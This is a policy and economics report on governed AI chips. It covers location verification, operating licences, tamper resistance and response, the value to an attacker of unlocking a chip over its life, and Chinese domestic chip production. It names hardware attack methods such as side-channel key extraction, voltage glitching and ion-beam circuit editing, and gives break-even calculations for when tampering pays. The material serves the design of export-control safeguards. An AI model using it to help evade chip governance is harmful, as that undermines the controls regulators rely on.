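# Setting tamper resistance for governed AI chips when the attacker's alternatives change over time

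## Governed chips and the attacker's cheapest alternative

A governed AI chip has a built-in mechanism that restricts, meters or reports how or where people use it. Interest in such chips grew with US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Those controls take effect at the border. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that once a chip has left the country, neither its exporter nor US officials can reliably know who holds it. A mechanism inside the chip would keep working after the sale. It could also support a treaty by letting states check one another's claims about how much computing they used to train AI models.

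All of this depends on the mechanism surviving attempts to defeat it. An attacker here is anyone who makes such an attempt, whether a company, a criminal group or a state. The term is morally neutral, as is "adversary" in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which gives the example of a company trying to evade regulations.

### Location reporting and operating licences

The two mechanisms discussed most often are tracking chips after sale and stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted US regulators to write rules for both.

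To report its location, the chip exchanges signed messages with servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before a reply limits how far away the chip can be. A ten-millisecond round trip, for instance, means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The method is coarse, but it can identify the country in most cases. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

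An operating licence is a time-limited cryptographic permission that a chip needs to keep working at full speed. The manufacturer or a regulator renews it at intervals, and can withhold renewal if an unauthorised party obtains the chip. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has lapsed runs at 1% of its normal performance. In a variant from CNAS's working paper, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations.

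Most such mechanisms are still proposals or early products. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer firms that buy its chips and rent out the computing power) to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software reports on chips but does not restrict their use. When Nvidia first described its fleet-monitoring software, then an optional service, it said that the software could not alter a chip's configuration and that Nvidia's chips contained no hardware tracking or kill switches.

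The Chip Security Act would go further by having the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law. The version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, allows a year for the requirement to take effect and accepts periodic on-site audits as one way to comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association,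 told him privately that the company could comply. Hardware-enforced licences are further off. Ansari places them among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance is the amount of money, time and skill needed to defeat a chip's governance mechanism. Today's AI chips already contain some security hardware, but CNAS notes that designers of commercial versions do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

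Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find later. It does not physically prevent tampering, but it works where someone will inspect the chip and the attacker minds being caught. CNAS considers it a possibly sufficient standard where occasional physical inspections are possible.

Tamper response is what the chip does when it detects an intrusion. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing the AI chip and a supervising processor inside one enclosure. Breaching the enclosure would wipe the secret keys, and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Such a response makes tampering more expensive even when the attack usually works. If a method unlocks three chips out of four and ruins the fourth, and each chip costs $30,000, then each successful unlock costs an extra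 $10,000 in ruined chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions of their design may have to compromise on security.

### When protection is enough

No enclosure can withstand unlimited money and time, so a designer needs a standard for how much protection is enough. One economic standard is that protection suffices when tampering costs the attacker more than the cheapest other way to get ungoverned compute, meaning computing power that no governance mechanism restricts or reports. An attacker who compares the costs will then choose the alternative. The parts of this calculation have been published, but no published study puts them together, so the formula and worked examples below are original, and their prices are invented.

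If a chip passes the test, defeating its protection is no longer the attacker's cheapest way to get ungoverned compute, and further hardening wouldn't help until the other routes become more expensive. The attacker can still get ungoverned compute through those routes.

The attacker has four main alternatives. It can buy domestic chips, which are made in its own country without any foreign governance mechanism. It can buy smuggled chips that have no working governance mechanism. It can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre abroad. Or it can run legacy chips, which are capable chips made before governance mechanisms were built in. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), legacy chips will probably keep operating for years with limited or no guarantees about their use.

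Tampering has a price of its own, in two parts: the one-off cost of developing a method (F), and the cost of applying it to each chip (v), ruined chips included. If the attacker needs N chips, protection is enough when

F/N + v > b

where b is the benchmark cost, the cost per unit of compute by the cheapest alternative route at the scale the attacker needs. Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

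The left side of the test, the attacker's cost per chip, falls steeply with scale when most of the expense is in developing the method. If a method costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to apply, the total is $52,000 per chip for 100 chips but $2,050 per chip for 100,000. Exploiting a software flaw follows this pattern. When an attack needs laboratory work on every chip, the cost of applying it to each chip, v, dominates and keeps the left side high however many chips the attacker has.

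The benchmark cost, by contrast, rises with the number of chips the attacker wants, because cheap routes can supply only a limited number. An attacker who wants 100 chips can, for example, set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. CNAS describes a smuggler who used one in Malaysia to obtain 2,400 AI chips, installing them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Getting 100,000 chips that way would take more than forty consignments of the same size, each with its own risk of discovery.

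The amount of compute an attacker can rent is also limited. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, overseas data centres need a licence once they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. An H100 scores just under 16,000 points on the US export-control scale, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100-equivalents. The rule may never affect a Chinese start-up that needs 100, but for one that needs 100,000, domestic production may be the only large enough source.

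The benchmark for tamper resistance should therefore be the attacker's marginal cost, the price of the last unit they have to obtain, rather than the average cost. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 H100-equivalents. Legacy chips supply 1,000 at $15,000 each, smugglers supply 4,000 at $35,000, and the remaining 5,000 have to be domestic chips at $60,000. The average is $45,500, but the first governed chip the attacker unlocks replaces a domestic chip and saves $60,000. Tampering at $50,000 per chip would therefore pay, although a designer who used the average would have judged the protection adequate. If the attacker unlocked all 10,000, the saving per chip would fall to the average, so a benchmark set at the margin errs on the side of safety. An attacker who needed only 100 units could use legacy chips for all of them, so the benchmark for the same governed chip would be $15,000.

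The benchmark is also capped at what the compute is worth to the attacker. A criminal group that expects to earn $20,000 from a chip's work will not spend $60,000 on a domestic chip or on tampering, so protection that costs a little over $20,000 to defeat is enough to stop it. Without the cap, the test would seem to require absurdly strong protection where alternatives are very scarce, and infinite protection where the attacker has none. For a state that regards AI as a matter of national security, the cap may be so high that it never applies.

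All these prices are for the same amount of computing over the same period. A chip's unlocking value, which is what an attacker saves by unlocking it, also depends on how many years of work the chip has left.

### Three tiers of adversary

Attackers differ in skill as well as scale. Ansari (April 2026) sorts them into three tiers and objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a binary property.

Commercial actors, the lowest tier, want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the system's logic by modifying its firmware, disguising their workloads or exploiting mistakes in the licence check. Current techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. The most important is a start-up process that refuses any software the manufacturer hasn't signed.

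The middle tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions that could realistically carry out some physical attacks. They can use commercially available equipment to infer a secret key from a chip's power consumption, or to disturb the chip's voltage as it verifies a licence. Ansari doubts that one published design could withstand these attacks. The design scatters thousands of security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, which seems to leave little room for defences.

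States, the top tier, have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with an ion beam. These methods work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to use them on thousands of chips. The greater danger from states is a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run.

Protection therefore only needs to make circumvention more expensive than compliance for attackers in the two lower tiers, and to leave detectable evidence when the attacker is a state. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that cheating is detectable.

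The standard for states assumes that evidence of tampering will deter them, which holds only for a government that has signed an agreement and admits inspectors. A government that obtained its chips through smugglers and allows no inspections loses nothing by leaving marks. Even where inspections do happen, Rehman points out, periodic visits give the owner a chance to move incriminating hardware first. When evidence doesn't deter a state, cost is the only obstacle left, so the economic test applies to states as much as to anyone. The remark about scale is also a claim about cost, because editing chips one at a time is implausible as long as a cheaper option exists.

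For the lower tiers, Ansari compares the cost of tampering with the cost of complying, while the test above compares it with the cost of the next-best route. These costs can differ widely. If a firm may lawfully buy governed chips and its only burden is $2,000 per chip in fees and paperwork, it will comply once tampering costs more than that, whatever smuggled chips cost. A firm that export controls shut out altogether can comply only by going without, which costs it everything the compute would have earned, say $100,000 per chip. By Ansari's measure, the designer would have to make tampering cost more than $100,000. But if the firm can get smuggled chips for $35,000, any protection beyond that amount is wasted on it.

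The cap on the benchmark reconciles the two yardsticks. The cap is the value of ungoverned compute to the attacker, measured as the gain over complying. For the lawful buyer, it is the $2,000 of fees and paperwork. For the excluded firm, it is $100,000, and the benchmark is the smuggler's price.

### A yardstick that moves

So far the test compares two costs on a single date, but the designer has to commit long before then. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate security, and Ansari cites a further 4 years for the chips to spread widely enough. Broad coverage would therefore come five and a half to eight years after the work starts, and the last chips would still have their service life ahead of them. Software updates can renew part of the protection during that time, but nobody can replace the enclosure around a chip already in a customer's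 rack.

The cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative can change within days. The American rule on renting came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It made one route harder for large Chinese customers and, unless another was available at the same price, raised the reward for tampering with every governed chip they could access. Enforcement against smugglers has the same side effect. Progress in Chinese chipmaking lowers the reward, because cheaper domestic chips leave less to gain from unlocking a foreign one. The assessments of that progress that Ansari collects range from "generations behind" in key segments to near parity with recent Western designs. Protection that passes the test on the day of sale may be too weak three years later, or stronger and more expensive than necessary.

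## What unlocking a chip is worth at each age

An attacker who unlocks a governed chip can use it freely until it fails or is retired. Unlocking a chip with four years left is therefore worth more than unlocking one with six months left, unless the attacker's other ways of getting compute have become more expensive by the time the chip is that old. To set the level of protection, a designer has to estimate how long the chips will stay in use and what ungoverned compute will cost in each of those years.

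### From design to retirement

By CNAS's and Ansari's estimates, five and a half to eight years pass between the start of development and broad coverage. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar range by another method. They roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They base their estimate of how long the new chips would take to spread on an investigation by the research institute Epoch AI, which suggests that old chips remain useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation comes out. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. It would be longer if growth in the world's computing capacity slowed, because new chips would then take longer to outweigh the old ones. New firmware, or extra parts fitted to existing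 chips, could arrive sooner but might be easier to defeat.

Service life adds to this. Five years is a common planning figure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design for licence-checking circuits, assumes that each circuit receives two licences a day for five years. Some chips stay in use much longer, and nine years is a reasonable upper figure. On the fastest schedule, with five-year chips, the last chips of the initial rollout retire ten and a half years after development begins, and on the slowest, with nine-year chips, after 17 years. For a programme that began in December 2026, those dates would be mid-2037 and the end of 2043.

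Designers can strengthen the protection in later generations, so each enclosure only has to protect its own generation of chips. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that new generations of AI chips appear roughly every two years. If a design stays on sale for 2 years and the last chip sold then works for 5 to 9 years, the designer needs a forecast that reaches 7 to 11 years past the first sale, or 8.5 to 15 years past the start of development.

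### How long AI chips last

Operators replace few AI chips because of physical wear. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s, the Nvidia model before the H100, in 895 days because the chips would no longer start. They replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) converts these counts to annual rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. If these rates held, about 98% of the A100s and 96% of the H100s would last five years.

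Six replacements are a small sample, and Delta's chips had a fairly light load, with the A100s busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%. Zeoli describes a larger and busier system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia model, at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault too large for the chip's error correction.

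Other sources report much higher failure rates, but they count different events. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, 220 of them due to faulty chips or their memory. Those 220 amount to about nine a year per hundred chips. Zeoli points out that these were interruptions rather than replacements, and that a restart clears most memory errors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. An attacker can hardly return an unlocked chip to its manufacturer for repair, so unlocked chips may not last as long as lawful ones.

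Cloud companies mostly retire chips that still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after that model's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Chips installed later served for less time. Chips at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

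Cao and colleagues put a chip's typical first deployment in a commercial data centre at only about three years, which matches the warranty period. The chips then go to the second-hand market, and the team built a working cluster from 128 of them. Data centres discard these chips to make room for newer ones, but an attacker who cannot buy newer chips does not have that reason to stop using the old ones.

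Depreciation periods, the years over which companies spread a chip's purchase cost in their accounts, are weaker evidence. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more accurate. The National Law Review reports his estimate that switching to such short periods could reduce the big cloud providers' earnings by more than $176 billion over three years. Nvidia replied that its customers chose four to six years based on how long they actually use the chips. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment, while Meta lengthened its own.

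The argument has continued through 2026. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, was not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 18 November that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

Much of this dispute does not matter for chip security. An attacker with a chip already installed has spent the purchase money, and will keep using the chip for as long as its output is worth more than the electricity and floor space. One critic cited by Fortune uses a stricter test, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. A three-year life could therefore be right for an investor but much too short for the designer of a tamper-resistant enclosure.

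Rental prices support the longer lives. Amazon's cloud service launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020. Zeoli finds that six years later it rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year, while power and space cost about $0.40 an hour. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029. If rents kept falling by 18% a year, they would reach the cost of power and space in another five to seven years. Software support may end sooner. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its programming software after eight years. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), old chips keep their value partly because owners can move them to less demanding work.

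Rents can also rise. One-year contracts for the H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) attributes the high rents to a chip shortage, which also led Meta to extend the planned life of some older data centres. The shortage therefore made each year of a chip's work more valuable and extended some chips' working lives.

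### The value of the remaining years

A chip's unlocking value is the sum of what the attacker saves in each remaining year of the chip's life. For a chip of age *a* (in years), an original formula for it is

V(a) = Σ (q_t × b_t − m_t), summed over the years t = a + 1 to L

Here q_t is the compute the chip will deliver in year t, adjusted for the chance that it fails. The benchmark cost, b_t, should include everything the attacker would pay on the alternative route, including electricity. The cost of running the governed chip is m_t, and L is the last year in which the chip both works and is worth running.

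When the price of an attacker's cheapest alternative changes, the saving from unlocking a chip changes by a larger percentage, because running costs stay much the same. Suppose the cheapest alternative is to rent H100s on one-year contracts, and the attacker could run its own for $0.40 an hour. When the rent was $1.70 an hour, unlocking a chip of the same speed would have saved $1.30 an hour. At $2.35 the saving is $1.95, so a 38% rise in rent has increased the saving by 50%.

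Zeoli has in effect done this calculation for an H100 bought in late 2023, using market rents as the benchmark and assuming the chip is busy 70% of the time. After running costs, the chip earned about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At current contract rates, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. An attacker whose only alternative was renting at those prices would have saved about $101,000 over six years by unlocking the chip when it was new, and would save about $36,000 by unlocking it at three years old. For an attacker whom export controls shut out of the rental market, the benchmark is the price of getting computing power some other way, and the savings could be much larger.

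Of the measures Rajgopal distinguishes, replacement value is the closest to this saving. It is what the same computing capability would cost today, which neither the chip's book value nor its resale price measures. Rajgopal warns that replacement value is hard to estimate because chips differ in speed, memory and energy use, and a designer estimating the benchmark will have the same problem.

The formula gives the full gain only for an attacker who already holds the chip and has no other use for it. An attacker who must first buy the chip has to subtract its price, including the cost of getting it where it's wanted. If the unlocking value is $20,000 and a locked chip costs $12,000, the attacker has at most $8,000 to spend on tampering. A holder who could sell the chip is in the same position, because unlocking it means giving up the sale.

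Cao and colleagues found that by March 2026 the second-hand price of one version of the A100 had fallen from $12,000 at launch to $1,900, and that of a V100 from $10,000 to $60. If governed chips lose value in the same way, old ones will cost so little that buyers will gain nearly as much from unlocking them as existing holders do.

A company that tampers with a chip can also lose the lawful use of it. CNAS suggests that the issuer of operating licences could withhold them from an owner who refuses a legally required check. Suppose a chip would earn $12,000 in licensed work over its remaining life, and the same amount of ungoverned compute would cost $20,000 elsewhere. Unlocking the chip would save the company $20,000 but lose it $12,000 in licensed work, for a net gain of only $8,000.

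This loss varies widely between attackers. A firm barred from having the chip has no licensed use to lose, and a lawful owner loses nothing if nobody notices the tampering. But if the issuer responds by cutting off all of an owner's chips, someone who owns 10,000 and unlocks 1,000 could lose the lawful use of all 10,000. Where the benchmark is at its cap, the designer should not subtract the loss again, because the cap already measures the gain over complying.

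### A five-year example

The prices in this example are invented. A chip lasts five years and delivers the same amount of compute each year. In the first year, unlocking it saves the attacker $10,000, which is the benchmark cost of that year's compute minus running costs. This benchmark then falls by 30% a year. The attacker already holds the chip and has no licensed use to lose.

The savings in the five years are $10,000, $7,000, $4,900, $3,430 and $2,401, so unlocking the chip is worth $27,731 on the day of sale. By the start of year 3, only the last three amounts are left, so the value is $10,731. The table compares this path with two others, in which the benchmark triples or halves at the start of year 3 and then keeps falling by 30% a year. Each column shows the value to an attacker who knows the whole path in advance.

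| Start of year | Benchmark keeps falling | Benchmark triples from year 3 | Benchmark halves from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day of sale) | $27,731 | $49,193 | $22,366 |
| 2 | $17,731 | $39,193 | $12,366 |
| 3 | $10,731 | $32,193 | $5,366 |
| 4 | $5,831 | $17,493 | $2,916 |
| 5 | $2,401 | $7,203 | $1,201 |

The value of unlocking a chip falls with age in every column, even where the benchmark triples, because each passing year removes that year's saving from the sum and adds nothing. The saving is never negative, since an attacker would switch off a chip that cost more to run than its compute was worth. So on a known path, a chip is never worth more to unlock than on the day of sale, provided the attacker values later savings as highly as immediate ones. If the attacker discounts later savings, the value can rise for a while, but only when the coming year's saving is smaller than the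 interest on the savings that follow it.

The estimated value of unlocking a chip can jump. Suppose that tighter enforcement closes the cheapest route at the start of year 3, unexpectedly tripling the benchmark. The estimate for a two-year-old chip rises overnight from $10,731 to $32,193, which is more than the $27,731 estimated when it was new. If tampering costs $30,000 per chip in total, the protection appeared to pass the test on the day of sale but fails it two years later, even though it has not become any weaker. An attacker who had foreseen the change would have valued unlocking the new chip at $49,193 and could have attacked it at once.

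A fall in the benchmark changes the value at sale less than the tripling, which raises it by 77%. If the benchmark halves from year 3, the value at sale is $22,366, about a fifth below the original estimate, because the first two years' savings are the largest and do not change. How much weight a designer should give to each path depends on how likely each is and on what extra protection costs.

As long as the benchmark keeps falling, uncertainty about the chip's service life matters less than uncertainty about the benchmark. If the chip lasted nine years instead of five, the value of unlocking it at sale would rise by only 15%, to $31,988. If the benchmark tripled, the extra years would matter more. A two-year-old chip with seven years left would then be worth $44,965 to unlock, compared with $32,193 for one with three. If a fifth of the surviving chips broke down each year and the attacker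 could not repair them, the value at sale would fall from $27,731 to about $21,500.

### How many chips make an attack pay

For a fleet of N chips of the same age, tampering pays when

F + vN < N × V(a)

where F is again the cost of developing the method and v the cost per chip. The attacker breaks even when N equals F divided by V(a) − v.

Suppose the method costs $200 million to develop and $5,000 per chip to apply. If unlocking a chip is worth $27,731, each chip contributes $22,731 towards the development cost, and the attacker breaks even at about 8,800 chips. For an attacker who foresees the tripling, unlocking is worth $49,193 per chip, and the break-even point falls to about 4,500 chips. An attacker with 2,400 chips, the number that one smuggler obtained through a Malaysian shell company, would lose money in both cases.

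If the benchmark keeps falling, the number of chips an attacker needs to make the attack worthwhile rises quickly as the chips age. It is about 34,900 at the start of year 3 and about 240,000 a year later. In year 5, unlocking a chip is worth less than the $5,000 it costs to apply the method, so the attack isn't worthwhile for a fleet of any size.

Most fleets contain chips of several ages, and one method may work on all that share a design. The attacker then adds up each age group's contribution, leaving out chips that are not worth the $5,000. With equal numbers of each age, the original path and the same costs, the attacker breaks even at about 4,760 chips of each age from new to three years old, or about 19,000 in all. Chips the attacker buys later also count while the method still works on them.

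N can also include chips that the attacker doesn't own. A group that develops a method could sell it or unlock other people's chips for a fee, which would spread the cost over many small fleets. For a single large attacker, the average value of unlocking a chip falls as N grows, because the later chips replace cheaper compute. Multiplying the first chip's value by N therefore overstates the total.

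An attacker that starts developing an unlocking method only after the benchmark has jumped loses part of the gain while it works. In the example, if the method were ready when the benchmark tripled, the attacker would need about 7,400 two-year-old chips to break even. If development took a year from that point, the chips would be three years old and worth $17,493 each to unlock, and the attacker would need about 16,000. A state that expects its other routes to close can avoid this delay by developing the method in advance.

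## Domestic chip production and how its cost falls

For an attacker who needs tens of thousands of chips, the price of domestic chips may set the benchmark cost. That price tends to fall as the domestic industry matures.

China is the best-documented case. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the leading Chinese foundry, makes chips to other firms' designs. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the largest Chinese memory maker. The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be made, and in late 2026 that input is memory.

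### The chain from lithography to software

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints each fine pattern in several exposures, which probably lowers yield and efficiency (TrendForce, 2025). According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the process that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and doubts that China will make its own advanced machines before 2030.

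Progress with simpler machines has been faster. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that a Shanghai manufacturer says its lithography machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. But these are "dry" machines, which lack the layer of water that lets better deep-ultraviolet machines print finer patterns.

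Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer carries many dies, the separate pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has a yield of

yield = e^(−D × A)

Yield drops quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of roughly the larger size, and its successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of roughly the smaller size. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. The 70% is an assumption, so these percentages only illustrate the effect of size.

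Wafer capacity is not the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a wafer holds 140 dies, 35% of them work and packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, that output takes about 4,500 wafers a month, or about 8% of the capacity forecast for 2026. Phone processors and rival AI chips use the same production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Cambricon could reach its target only if SMIC shifted capacity between several important customers.

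High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies that supply data to the processor at high speed. South Korean and American firms dominate the market, and the United States tightened controls on sales to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) says Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, typically for several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

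Chinese HBM production is growing fast from a small base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and will reach 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Turning wafers into finished AI chips takes about five months, so chips finished in 2027 need wafers started by about July of that year. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC, will supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 Ascend chips. CXMT has also planned a stock-market listing, which SemiAnalysis expected to be the largest by any Chinese chip company (*China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*).

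Packaging joins the dies and memory into one unit. Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Transistor density rises by only about a fifth over the same span, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Both make failures more likely, and a failed package wastes all the good dies and memory inside it.

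China has long experience in packaging, and export controls do not cover much of the equipment. Huawei plans to stack the processor dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding, which it is introducing first in phone chips. Large AI dies will be harder to stack. At the 12% yield in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of two-die stacks would work if Huawei bonded the dies without first removing the defective ones.

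Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed its users get. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. If an Ascend does only two-thirds as much work as an Nvidia chip with the same rated speed, the real cost of its compute is 50% higher than the rated cost.

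This limit could change quickly, because better software also speeds up chips that are already installed. The Ascend 950 has hardware support for CUDA's style of programming, which should make CUDA programs easier to port. DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips. Domestic chips are therefore a better substitute for an attacker who wants to run models than for one who wants to train them, so the benchmark for the same governed chip can depend on the attacker's purpose.

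### Yield and the cost of a working chip

The cost of a working chip with two processor dies is roughly

(2W / (n × y) + M + P) / p

where W is the cost of a wafer, n the number of dies on it, y the die yield, M the cost of memory, P the cost of packaging and other parts, and p the share of packages that work. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and holds 140 dies with a yield of 35%. Memory costs $6,000, packaging and other parts cost $1,000, and 80% of packages work. These prices are invented, but they follow Reuters' report that memory makes up a large share of the production cost. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

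| Change | Cost per working chip | Working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,260 | 19.6 |
| Die yield doubles to 70% | $9,005 | 39.2 |
| Share of packages that work rises to 95% | $7,798 | 23.3 |
| Memory price halves | $5,510 | 19.6 |

Doubling the die yield reduces the cost by only 3%, because silicon is a small part of it. Even if wafers cost three times as much, the saving would be about 7%. Yield matters far more when wafers are scarce, since doubling it doubles the number of chips the foundry can deliver. As long as memory limits production, though, the extra dies would have to wait for memory, and neither output nor cost would change much. News of better yields at SMIC is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark will soon fall, and a designer would learn more from the price and supply of HBM.

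### Huawei's roadmap and output

Huawei has kept to its published dates so far. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) lists the schedule the company announced in September 2025: the Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter, the 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. By the summer, Huawei was quoting customers prices for the 950DT, which it still promised for the fourth quarter.

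In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next generation of AI chips. *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that the training version of the 960 is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and a version that processes users' prompts is due in the third quarter. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) adds that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

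A launch date doesn't show that an attacker can buy 10,000 of the chips. Huawei may also have met its first deadline by using slower memory. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses a cheaper type of memory that China can make in quantity, and the chip has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. The 950PR accounts for about 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026.

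The table's 2024 figure comes from SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and its estimates for 2025 onwards come from Epoch AI.

| Year | Ascend output | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 chips | Shipments |
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | Includes foreign dies and memory |
| 2026 | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100-equivalents) | Includes stockpiled and smuggled memory |
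| 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Only Chinese-made HBM |
| 2030 | 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents | Optimistic growth in Chinese memory |

The 2026 total is less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship, or 6% at the edge of Epoch's confidence intervals. In 2028, Nvidia's output would still be more than 20 times Huawei's, even at the extremes.

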